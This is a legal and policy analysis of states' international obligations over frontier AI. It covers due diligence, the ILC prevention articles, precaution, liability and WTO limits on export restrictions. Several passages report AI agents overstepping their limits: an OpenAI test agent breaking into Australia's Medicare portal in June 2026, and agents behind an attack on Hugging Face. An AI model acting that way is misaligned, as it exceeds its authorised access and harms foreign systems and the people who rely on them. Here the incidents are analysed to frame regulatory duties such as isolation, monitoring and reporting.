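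The Court returned to the rule on 23 July 2025, in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant environmental harm, so a state may be able to object to a breach even if it is not the main victim. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) notes the Court's conclusion that a state may also breach its obligations by regulating private actors inadequately. The opinion is authoritative but not binding, as Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations* points out. Because it concerns the environment, a lawyer who relies on it in a dispute about AI is arguing by analogy.

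Inadequate regulation matters here because private companies develop most frontier AI, and a company's conduct does not normally count as the state's own. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that even a state that finances, equips and helps to plan a private group's operation may not have the "effective control" required for the operation to count as the state's own. Australia could hardly claim that the United States broke into its Medicare portal, so it would have to argue that the US government took too little care over what OpenAI was doing.

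### How much care is enough?

During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it against Union merchant ships. The United States demanded compensation from Britain for letting the ship leave. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States argued that it meant care in proportion to the danger and to the power of the state exercising it. In 1872 the arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold. They leaned towards the American definition and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend its laws if these were insufficient.

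The case concerned the duties of neutrals in wartime, under rules both governments had accepted beforehand, so it is not direct authority for AI exports. But its reasoning would make it awkward for the US government to argue that it could not supervise AI tests because Congress had never passed a law about them. Governments sometimes accept blame for lax regulation. After an accident at the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not exercised due diligence in regulating the industry.

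Both episodes appear in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of legal experts who codify and develop international law for the United Nations, and its 19 articles are the fullest account of what due diligence requires across borders. The General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2023), and no UN treaty had come out of them by 2015 (International Law Commission, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, 2015). Because the articles are not a treaty, they bind a state only so far as they reflect customary law. The general duty of prevention reflects customary law much more clearly than some of the procedures do.

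The Articles apply to activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another state. Such a risk may be "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" or a high probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous. The definition combines probability and magnitude, so a tiny chance of moderate damage falls outside it. Harm is significant if it is more than detectable and is objectively measurable, but it need not be serious.

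The low-probability part of the definition seems to fit fears about engineered viruses or loss of control. But officials can't combine a probability with a magnitude if nobody knows the probability, and the Articles give no figure for "low". Someone who thinks loss of control is implausible can accept the definition and still deny that it covers frontier AI.

A state is not responsible for consequences that no properly informed observer could have foreseen. But it cannot avoid responsibility by remaining ignorant, because it must take appropriate steps to identify risky activities and must keep up with new technology. The care required increases with the danger and with the state's resources. A rich country with capable technical agencies, such as the United States, would have to make a greater effort to prevent harm, but it would not have to guarantee success.

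### The steps before a release

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks. If the Articles applied, the home state would have to require authorisation before publication, and again before any major change to the project. It would base its decision on an assessment of the harm the model might cause in other countries. The developer could carry out the assessment itself, but the government would appoint a public or private authority to evaluate it and would be responsible for that authority's conclusions.

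If the assessment showed a risk of significant harm, the home state would have to notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind the assessment. It would then have to wait up to six months for their replies before deciding on the release. Any of them could ask for consultations about preventive measures. The home state would have to consult in good faith, but if the talks failed, it could still authorise the release as long as it took the other states' interests into account.

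The consultations are meant to reach an equitable balance of interests. Article 10 lists factors to weigh, including the degree of risk, the means of preventing or repairing the harm, the cost of prevention and whether the same result could be reached more safely. The parties also consider the standards the affected state applies to similar activities, so a government that lets its own developers publish equally dangerous models would have a weaker complaint about a foreign one.

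The same list includes the activity's advantages for the home state and its potential harm to the affected state. That fits a chemical plant that creates jobs in one country and sends smoke across the border. It fits AI less well, because hospitals at risk from a model in the affected state may also want to use it. The list is not exhaustive, so governments can count benefits abroad too, but they would have to do so on their own initiative.

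A state that has received no notice can request it. It must explain its grounds in writing, and a vague concern is not enough. If consultations follow, it may request safety measures and, where appropriate, a suspension of the activity for a reasonable period. The duty to exchange information continues after the release.

A large exception weakens these procedures. Article 14 of the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) lets a home state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, though it must still share as much as possible in good faith. For a frontier model, these two grounds could cover most of the information a foreign government would need to judge the danger.

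### Is precaution part of the duty?

Druzin and colleagues collect the rulings that connect precaution with due diligence. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor companies mining the deep seabed. It said that a sponsoring state must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even if the evidence is insufficient, and that a state that disregards them fails to exercise due diligence. In its 2024 climate opinion, the full tribunal similarly advised that states must apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gas pollution of the sea and may not wait for scientific certainty.

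Lawyers still dispute whether precaution is a rule of customary law in its own right. The Seabed Chamber saw only a trend in that direction. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as custom. Some scholars, including the environmental lawyers Owen McIntyre and Thomas Mosedale, believe that it already has that status, while Arie Trouwborst has argued that in general international law it covers only the environment. In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but did not accept that this shifts the burden of proof. That counts against the view that existing law already requires AI developers to prove safety before release, as the proposal in the last section would.

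The 2025 opinion strengthened the case for precaution. According to *Climate*, a summary from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), the Court held that states may not use a lack of absolute certainty as an excuse for inaction. But scientists have understood for decades how emissions warm the planet, and they now debate mostly how fast and how severe the effects will be. Scientists still disagree about whether loss of control over AI is a danger at all, and neither climate opinion settles what a state must do when the existence of a danger is disputed.

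AI policy may not depend on whether precaution is a rule of customary law. If precaution is part of due diligence, as the law of the sea rulings suggest, it applies wherever a state already owes due diligence. The UK AI Security Institute's test results are fairly clear "plausible indications" that frontier agents can attack weakly protected networks. A home state that owed other countries due diligence could not ignore those results just because nobody has calculated the probability of a disaster.

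Precaution may require only modest steps. In 2001 Ireland asked the law of the sea tribunal to stop Britain from opening the MOX plant, a nuclear fuel facility on the Irish Sea. The tribunal instead told both countries to exchange information about the risks and work out how to deal with them, because "prudence and caution" required it.

### The argument from the right to life

Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They get there by combining precaution with human rights law. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

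1. AI may threaten human life on a vast scale, although experts disagree about how likely this is.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law and extends beyond the environment.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, including threats that come from private companies or from no human agent.
4. This obligation covers grave threats even when their likelihood is uncertain.
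5. It covers people in other countries if the threat originates in the state's territory.
6. States with AI developers must therefore regulate them to reduce the danger.

The third premise has solid support. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect people from some natural disasters, so it should not matter that a rogue AI system is not a person. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies.

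The support for the fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Druzin and colleagues cite European Court of Human Rights cases about a rubbish tip and a reservoir close to people's homes, where the authorities had a duty to act before anyone was hurt. In the rubbish tip case, experts had warned the Turkish authorities of a methane explosion two years before it happened. The danger was physical and well understood, and only its timing was uncertain. When people living near a Swiss nuclear power station challenged the renewal of its licence, the court rejected their complaint because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger.

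Another of their cases, *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, concerned Torres Strait Islanders who feared that the sea would make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Human Rights Committee considered a threat that far ahead, which helps the argument. But a majority found that Australia had not violated the right to life, and the islanders won on other grounds. The Committee has explicitly endorsed precaution for environmental threats, but applying that precaution to AI depends on the second premise, which is disputed.

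The fifth premise is the most open to challenge. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states can be responsible for significant harm to people abroad if the cause lies in their territory. The European Court took the opposite view in 2024, when young people in Portugal tried to sue 32 other countries over their emissions. It found that those countries had no jurisdiction over the applicants. The United States is not a party to the Inter-American convention. It has ratified the Covenant but denies that its duties under it extend to people outside its territory. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

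Human rights law has courts and committees that already hear complaints, but this is only a small advantage against the main home states. Individuals can't take the United States to the Human Rights Committee, although another state could, and the Committee can only make recommendations. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is customary law, so it binds states even without a treaty. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether states owe this duty to foreigners abroad.

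Even if all the premises hold, governments could largely choose how to meet the obligation. They would have to assess the risk and create a framework for licensing and supervising dangerous activities, but Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation for others to work out. Their argument offers reasonable support for supervising frontier developers, but it does not specifically support restricting foreigners' access to models.

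### Can software cause the right kind of harm?

The no-harm rule avoids the dispute about human rights abroad, because a state owes this duty to other states. But the Articles of 2001 cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", so both the activity and the way it causes harm must be physical. The International Law Commission added this limit to exclude matters such as monetary policy, which can badly hurt other countries without anything physical crossing the border.

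An AI agent that opened the gates of a foreign dam might fall under the Articles because the flood would be physical, though one could object that the program itself has no dangerous physical property. An agent that merely copied files probably would not. This requirement of physical harm applies only to the Articles, which leave other customary duties intact. The wording in Corfu Channel covers acts contrary to the rights of other states, which is broad enough to include a break-in that damages nothing.

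States disagree about whether that older duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts by computer. France, Germany and the Netherlands regard due diligence as binding online. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that there is enough state practice to establish such a rule, and the United States has not accepted one. Australia has said that a state should take reasonable steps if it knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory and is able to stop it.

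A duty that applies only when a state actually knows about the harmful activity would do little to stop runaway agents. In June 2026 not even OpenAI had noticed the Medicare break-in, so the US government could hardly have been expected to stop it. The norm also refers to internationally wrongful acts, which are normally committed by states, so a private company's accident may not count.

Crimes that foreign users commit with an exported model raise a further difficulty, because the criminal's free choice comes between the home state's decision and the harm. The commentary to the Articles gives the example of a weapons stockpile. The Articles cover the risk that the stockpile explodes by accident, but not the risk that someone uses the weapons in a war, because storing weapons does not by itself lead to their use. An AI agent that escapes from a test resembles the accidental explosion, while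 a gang that downloads a model and uses it to attack a bank resembles the use of the weapons in war.

But the comparison doesn't free home states from all responsibility for preventing misuse. Britain did not sail the *Alabama*, and nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, yet both were responsible for failing to deal with what others were doing or about to do. Their responsibility depended on how much they knew and whether they could act. When people use a model remotely, its developer can see suspicious requests and close the account, so the home state can ask a good deal of the developer. Once people have downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor the state can do much. They therefore need to take care before publication, when the eventual criminal is still unknown and the legal link to the crime is weakest.

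### What Washington would have had to do about Medicare

The Medicare incident is simpler in one way, because OpenAI was running the agent itself and no foreign user was involved. Leaving aside the doubts about physical harm, the table shows how the Articles would apply to the test if they covered it.

| Step | What Washington would have had to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Require permission before OpenAI gave unreleased agents access to the open internet | Companies run far too many tests for separate permits; a general licence with conditions would be more practical |
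| Risk assessment | Make OpenAI examine whether an agent might enter foreign systems, and appoint a public or private body to check the answer | That body would need staff who understand the tests |
| Notification | Warn the states likely to be affected | An agent on the open internet can reach a website in any country |
| Consultation | Discuss safeguards with any of those states on request | Talks with dozens of governments could outlast the usefulness of the test |
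| Emergency notice | Tell Australia "without delay" once the break-in came to light | Washington can pass on only what the company reports |

The US government would first have had to know that such tests were taking place, that the model lacked its usual safeguards and that it could reach the internet. It is a close question whether the government should also have foreseen a break-in. The UK AI Security Institute had reported in April that a frontier model was capable of taking over a simulated company network, but in June there was less public evidence that an agent would attack a foreign website when its task was to look up medical spending.

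After OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, a properly informed government would find it hard to call a similar incident unforeseeable. If another agent broke into a foreign ministry during a poorly isolated test in 2027, the home state would have a much weaker excuse than it would have had in June 2026.

The clearest failure was the delay in warning Australia. If American law had required OpenAI to report the break-in as soon as its security team recorded it, and officials had passed the report on, Australia could have learned of the weakness at least four weeks sooner. Such a law is one of the "suitable monitoring mechanisms" that a state could set up under Article 5. It wouldn't have helped between June and August, when OpenAI didn't know about the break-in, unless it also required companies to monitor their agents during tests.

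A formal Australian claim would still face a serious obstacle, because access to aggregate statistics and file names is probably not significant harm. The Articles cover the risk an activity creates as well as the damage it causes, so Australia could reasonably ask what else the agent might have reached. Australia would have a better case for demanding future safeguards than for accusing the United States of a past breach.

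### What the duty requires short of a ban

Under Article 3, a home state must prevent significant harm or, if it cannot, reduce the risk as far as possible. For AI agents being tested, this duty could mean isolating them from the internet by default, monitoring them in real time, and reporting break-ins to the government and the victim. For models that foreigners use remotely, it could mean safety tests before release and checks on customers who want dangerous capabilities. These measures do not require the home state to turn foreign customers away.

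The notification procedure needs to be adapted, since a six-month pause while nearly 200 governments study a model would amount to a ban on most releases. The commentary allows states to exchange information through international organisations when many states are affected. A home state might send one confidential assessment to the network of AI safety institutes, give the institutes a few weeks to respond, and contact individual countries only about dangers specific to them. This is looser than the procedure in the Articles, but governments might be more willing to follow it.

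Published weights are the hardest case. The home state cannot usefully withdraw permission after publication, so if tests reveal a disastrous capability and no safeguard survives further training, refusing publication may be the only appropriate measure. The refusal would normally cover publication at home as well as abroad, because people in other countries could download weights published at home.

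Existing AI treaties add little. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. Druzin and colleagues note that it requires parties to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but does not specifically address existential risk.

A state that adopts a restriction to meet the no-harm rule is acting to protect other countries, because it owes the duty to them. A government that withholds chips to preserve its own military lead needs a different legal justification, even if a rival's neighbours welcome the policy, and it should not claim to be fulfilling a duty to other countries.

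### Who pays after the harm is done?

The due diligence standard can leave foreign victims without compensation. If a home state took every reasonable precaution and an AI agent still wrecked a foreign hospital's computers, the state would have broken no duty and would owe nothing under the no-harm rule. The hospital would have to sue the developer, probably abroad, and show what went wrong inside a system that even its makers do not fully understand. Article 15 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm would help a little, because it bars the home state from denying foreign victims access to its courts on the basis of nationality or residence.

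Tran looks for remedies in fields that have faced similar problems. One is strict liability, under which a victim has to prove that the system caused the harm but not that the developer was careless. Another is liability channelling, used in nuclear power, which directs claims to one party, usually the plant's operator, so that victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. An AI treaty might channel claims to the company that ran the agent. Services Australia could then have claimed the cost of repairing its portal from OpenAI without having to prove negligence.

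Channelling liability to one company is harder when several helped build the product. If a local firm adapts an open model into a medical chatbot, it may be the easiest party for victims to find but the least able to pay them. A collective fund could cover such cases, like the programmes countries have created to compensate people injured by vaccines. Developers would pay into the fund in advance, and victims would apply to it instead of suing.

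The right arrangement depends on the type of harm. Tran borrows the political scientist Louis Pauly's classification of risks by complexity and by how quickly people must respond. Private insurers can handle simple losses with identifiable victims, such as those from a chatbot's errors. Losses from a nuclear accident may exceed what insurers can pay, so the state often covers those above a ceiling. An AI-assisted attack on several countries' infrastructure would need fast coordination between governments, which Tran models on the International Monetary Fund's role in financial crises. Slow, diffuse harms are the most difficult because nobody feels much urgency and it is hard to tell who caused what.

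Tran describes these options without proposing a specific institution, since rivalry between the leading AI powers makes a binding agreement unlikely for now. Reform has been difficult even within one jurisdiction. The European Union updated its product liability rules but never adopted a separate directive on AI liability. Using public money may also be unfair, because taxpayers have some reason to insure vaccines, which protect everyone, but less reason to insure a private company's AI products. Contributions from developers would avoid that objection, though no fund is likely to be large enough to cover the worst outcomes.

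The International Law Commission also drafted principles on compensation for cross-border harm. It gave them the same scope as the Articles on prevention, so they too cover only physical consequences. A country might be able to invoke them if its bridges collapsed after an AI-assisted attack, but probably not if it lost its citizens' medical records.

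## May a state restrict AI exports under trade law?

Under international law, a state may restrict its exports unless it has agreed otherwise. In a 1986 case about the American trade embargo against Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice said that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty commits it to. The embargo was still unlawful because it breached the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce.

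Most states have given up part of this freedom by joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules bind the United States, China and more than 160 other members. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibits most restrictions on exporting goods, subject to exceptions, but the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has no such prohibition. A home state's freedom to restrict AI therefore depends largely on which agreement applies.

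### Is a model a good or a service?

Chips are goods, and remote access to a model looks like a service. Weights are harder to classify. In 1997 the WTO's Appellate Body treated a magazine as a good because its articles and advertisements, though they have features of a service, come together in a physical product. A hard drive containing weights might be a good for the same reason, but someone who downloads the same file receives no physical product. If the developer gives the weights away, there may be no trade at all.

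The WTO's programme on electronic commerce was supposed to settle whether digital products such as model weights are goods or services, but members were still negotiating after 25 years, according to IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence*. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* calls the classification a strategic choice. A home state that wants to restrict weights would prefer to call them a service, while a receiving state that wants to challenge the restriction would call them a good. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021) rejects the view that AI falls outside trade law altogether, and few lawyers would now defend it.

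### Limits on selling AI services abroad

The services agreement does not normally stop a state from limiting its own companies' sales abroad. The fullest treatment is *Export Policies and the General Agreement on Trade in Services* (Adlung, 2014), a WTO working paper that gives only Adlung's own views, but the text of the agreement supports him. The agreement defines trade in services broadly enough to include an American chatbot answering questions from Kenya, but its main duties protect only the services and suppliers of other members. The United States owes those duties to foreign companies, but not to OpenAI, Anthropic or their foreign customers.

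Under the GATS, a home state may also treat destinations differently. The GATT requires a member to apply the same export formalities to all other members, but the GATS requires equal treatment only of foreign suppliers, not of foreign customers. A government could therefore let its companies serve Japan and forbid them to serve Brazil. Adlung, writing 12 years before the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, remarked that one might see this as a gap in the agreement, but he knew of no trade friction that had resulted from it.

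The rules are different if the company is foreign-owned. Suppose a French developer serves Brazilian customers from a subsidiary's data centre in Virginia. WTO panels ruled in cases about Mexican telecommunications (2004) and Chinese electronic payments (2012) that a member's promise to admit foreign suppliers also covers what those suppliers sell abroad from its territory. If the United States had made that promise for the relevant sector without reservations, it could not cap the French subsidiary's foreign sales, though it could cap OpenAI's. Members make such promises sector by sector. Adlung reports that the average member had made commitments in no more than a third of some 160 sectors, and developed countries in about two-thirds. He found no member that had specifically reserved a right to restrict exports.

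A foreign company might also have a claim about how it is treated in the home state's own market. If Washington barred foreigners from using an American model, a Canadian firm that sells American businesses a coding assistant built on that model would have a worse product, while its American rivals kept their access. Where the United States has promised to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own, Canada could argue that the ban broke the promise. No panel appears to have ruled on such a claim, and the claim would help only firms that sell into the United States.

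### Goods and the exception for life and health

Chips, and weights if they are goods, come under much stricter rules. Article XI of *The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* prohibits export restrictions "other than duties, taxes or other charges" and lists export licences among the prohibited measures. A government may temporarily restrict exports of food or other essential products during a critical shortage, but this exception does not cover a product that is dangerous rather than scarce. It may also tax exports, although the US constitution forbids the US government from doing so.

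A government that restricts exports to protect people would invoke Article XX(b), which allows measures "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Panels ask how much the measure contributes to that aim and whether the government could reasonably have used one that restricts trade less. The measure must also not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail, or be a disguised restriction on trade.

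Scientific disagreement does not rule out this defence. Canada, an asbestos exporter, challenged France's asbestos ban at the WTO, and the Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001. It said that a member may choose its own level of protection, need not quantify the risk, and may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. These findings would help a government that restricted an AI model because some qualified experts thought it dangerous. But scientists had long known that asbestos causes cancer, so the case is a weaker guide to disputed dangers such as loss of control over AI.

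It is also unclear whether the exception for protecting life covers people abroad. France was protecting people in France, whereas an export restriction may be meant to save lives in other countries. A similar question arose in a 1998 case, in which the United States relied on the neighbouring exception for conservation to defend a ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. The Appellate Body did not decide whether that exception stops at the border, because the turtles also swam through American waters. A state restricting AI exports could make a similar argument, since a model that can disable hospitals abroad can also disable hospitals at home.

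### Who decides what national security requires?

Article XXI, the security exception, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to traffic in arms or in other goods bound directly or indirectly for a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The word "its" limits the exception to restrictions that protect the member itself, so a government that wants to shield third states from a model has to show that its own security is also at stake, or use Article XX.

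Article XXI also allows states to act under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace. In 2004 the Security Council obliged all states to control exports of technology that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A home state could list the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities as such technology, then argue that the UN required the restriction. That argument is untested, and it would not cover models whose main danger is hacking.

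No WTO panel had interpreted Article XXI until Ukraine complained about Russia. From 2016 Russia made Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus, and banned some from crossing Russia at all. Russia said that it had acted in an emergency and that nobody else could review its judgment. It described the emergency only indirectly, by posing a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country and then pointing to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own trade reports about the annexation of Crimea and the war in the east.

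Under the WTO panel report *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel decides whether one of the listed situations exists, because the list would be pointless if each government could judge for itself whether its situation qualified. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state; ordinary political and economic disputes are not enough. The member decides what its essential security interests are and what it needs to do to protect them, but it must do so in good faith. It must describe those interests, giving more detail the further the situation is from war, and the link between them and the measure must be at least plausible.

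The panel ruled for Russia, finding its description of its interests "minimally satisfactory" given how close the emergency was to war. *Separating the Political from the Economic* criticises the result because Russia's obvious economic motives for the restrictions cast doubt on its good faith. The plausibility test is lenient, but a state can fail it. In 2020 another panel found no plausible link between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari company's sports coverage.

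The United States holds that panels cannot review these claims. It told the panel in the Russian case that the dispute was "non-justiciable", because there are no legal criteria for judging what a member considers essential to its security. The WTO panel rejected this argument, finding support in the 1947 negotiations, when the American delegation was divided. Some delegates wanted their country to be free to act as it saw fit, while others feared that other governments would abuse the same freedom. The American delegate eventually told the conference that the exception should not be so broad that countries could use it for commercial purposes.

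The same record partly supports the American position. The delegate also said that nobody could call an action under the exception a violation, though a country that suffered from it could still seek redress. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) makes a similar proposal in *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2023). It says an affected member should bring a "non-violation" claim, which seeks compensation because a measure has deprived the member of benefits it expected, even if the measure was lawful. That would leave security decisions to governments but let other countries rebalance the terms of trade.

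### The steel cases and acting before an emergency

China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey directly challenged the American position after the United States put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium in 2018 and defended them on security grounds. The United States argued that the world's oversupply of steel was an emergency in international relations, as Johnson explains in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*. The panels did not accept this argument and, according to Third World Network, recommended in December 2022 that the United States bring the tariffs into line with the GATT.

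The United States did not comply. USTR (2022) announced on the day the rulings were published that it would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels", and in January 2023 it appealed. The Appellate Body had been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. The appeal therefore put the rulings on hold indefinitely, as the law firm's alert *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* points out. Any government that loses a case over AI exports could suspend the ruling in the same way, unless it has joined the substitute appeal system that China, the European Union and others set up in 2020.

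One of USTR's objections was that the panels let a country act only once it is too late. It quoted the ruling in a related dispute over goods from Hong Kong, which required something close to a breakdown in relations between states, and argued that governments must anticipate threats to their security. This is a reasonable objection to the emergency clause, because a precautionary restriction is meant to prevent an emergency that has not yet happened. But the clause on military supplies requires no emergency, so a home state can refuse to equip a foreign army in peacetime. Article XX(b) also does not require anyone to have been hurt already.

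### What trade law expects of provisional measures

The WTO has a separate agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, which includes a rule for acting on incomplete evidence. It does not govern AI exports. It deals mainly with governments that protect life and health in their own territory from pests, diseases and unsafe food. But it shows how judges can review a precaution without requiring proof of harm. Members must normally base such measures on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 lets them act provisionally without one, and in 1999 the Appellate Body read four conditions into it:

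1. The scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the relevant information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

Japan failed the last two in that case, which concerned its tests on imported fruit. In 2003 the Appellate Body also distinguished "insufficient" evidence from "uncertain" evidence. Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. If scientists can carry out the assessment but its result leaves some doubt, the government must rely on the assessment.

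In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged the European Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European Union defended the ban under the general precautionary principle rather than Article 5.7. The Appellate Body replied that the principle is reflected in Article 5.7 but does not excuse a member from assessing the risk. The European studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. A government would have the same problem if it cited a survey of experts worried about AI in general to restrict a particular model.

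*EC – Biotech*, decided in 2006, concerned the European Union's halt, in effect, on approving genetically modified crops between 1999 and 2003, and bans on particular crops by six of its member states. The panel found that the halt had caused undue delay in at least one approval. It also found that the national bans did not count as provisional measures, because European scientific committees had already assessed the crops and the evidence was therefore sufficient. In January 2023, the Office of the US Trade Representative was still complaining about slow European approvals.

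A home state could apply the four conditions to a hold on publishing a model's weights. It would publish as much of the test results behind the hold as it safely could, commission the missing tests and set a date for review. The first condition is easy to meet for a model whose biological abilities nobody has measured. It would be harder to meet for hacking abilities, because the UK AI Security Institute has already tested them repeatedly, and a government might have to use those results to justify a lasting restriction. The third condition also rules out a delay during which the government learns nothing.

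### Three restrictions compared

The table assumes that weights are goods.

| Restriction | Exception it would need | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for exporting weights to any country | Life and health, Article XX(b) | Whether a milder measure would work |
| A ban on exports to one country | Security, Article XXI(b) | Proof of an emergency or of a military customer |
| A ban on selling abroad what is lawful at home | Life and health, or security | Why the product is acceptable at home |

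A worldwide licence treats all foreign countries alike, so it is the easiest of the three to defend as a measure to protect others. A complaining state would say that the developer could instead keep the weights and offer monitored remote access, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The home state could answer that monitored access leaves out buyers who need their own copy, and that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusals. This answer fails if the developer may still publish the weights at home. The licence is also harder to defend if officials routinely approve allies and refuse everyone else.

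Article XX(b) is a poor fit for a ban on exports to one country, since criminals elsewhere could misuse the same model. The military clause plainly covers a sale to an army laboratory, but to apply it to a hospital or a games studio, the exporting state would need evidence that such buyers pass the technology on to the armed forces. If the state relied on an emergency instead, it would have to show a near-breakdown in relations. Rivalry would not be enough, and the claim would be hard to support while the two countries still trade on a large scale. According to *Separating the Political from the Economic*, it remains open whether a panel would impose a heavier burden in a dispute far removed from armed conflict.

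An export ban is hardest to justify when the product remains lawful at home. A February 1947 draft of the GATT would have allowed health restrictions on imports only if the importing country had corresponding safeguards at home. The negotiators dropped that condition, but the rule against arbitrary discrimination has a similar effect. China faced a related difficulty when it limited exports of coke and other raw materials and said that this reduced pollution from producing them. In 2011 a WTO panel found that China could have controlled the pollution directly and had not shown that the limits made a material difference. A state that bans only exports of an AI system could argue that it can arrest people who misuse the system at home but not abroad. That argument is fair if the concern is crime, but weak if the concern is accidents.

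If the company offers the model only by remote access, the same ban probably needs no exception, except to answer the claims open to foreign-owned suppliers and competitors. The US restriction of June 2026 was of this kind, so WTO law would have done little to prevent it, whatever authority the government had under American export law.

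## How do the United States and China control the export of AI models and computing power?

American export law starts from a list of controlled items. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of commercial technology with possible military uses, gives each kind of item a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. Suppose a company in Texas wants to send a server full of these chips to Malaysia. It checks whether the chips have enough processing power to count as the listed item, and whether the destination requires a licence. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and Malaysia was not among them. But they needed one for any customer with its headquarters or parent company in China, even if the server was going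 to Malaysia.

If the company needs a licence, the licence policy determines whether officials presume refusal, presume approval, or decide case by case. The company may also qualify for an exemption, for example because the order is small or the buyer is a trusted partner.

A government also has to decide whether delivery to a customer, remote access or publication counts as an export of model weights. The United States has changed its answer since January 2025, and China has proposed its own.

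### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations such as multiplications) to the American control list, under the number 4E091. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, traces the figure to a 2023 executive order by Biden and notes that California's AI law SB 53 uses it too. The amount of training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it without testing the model.

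The rule also required licences for advanced chips going to any country. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a tiered system with 18 countries in the top tier, and limits on how many chips some approved buyers in each of the other countries could receive. Israel and much of the European Union were outside the top tier.

Published model weights were exempt from the controls. A developer might have needed a licence to send a closed model to one company in Israel, but it could have published the same weights for anyone to download, including in Iran. The exemption followed an old principle of American export law, which generally leaves published information uncontrolled. The controls were backwards as a precaution against misuse, because they exempted publication, the transfer that is hardest to reverse. They make more sense if the aim was to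 stop rivals from obtaining what American developers wanted to keep secret.

The Bureau justified the rule on grounds of American national security and foreign policy, according to *人工智能扩散框架* (赛迪智库, 2025), a Chinese think tank's translation for its government. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) lists the dangers the Bureau had in mind as military applications, weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance. Surveillance mostly threatens the citizens of the country that carries it out, so preventing it would protect people abroad, but the rule's other aims were to protect the United States.

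The rule also addressed a way around the chip controls. A Chinese company that cannot buy American chips may rent them from a cloud provider to train a model. The finished weights are then stored on the provider's computers, and transferring them to the company is an export. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* explains that the rule created a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to such an export without a license, which in effect restricted what providers could offer Chinese customers.

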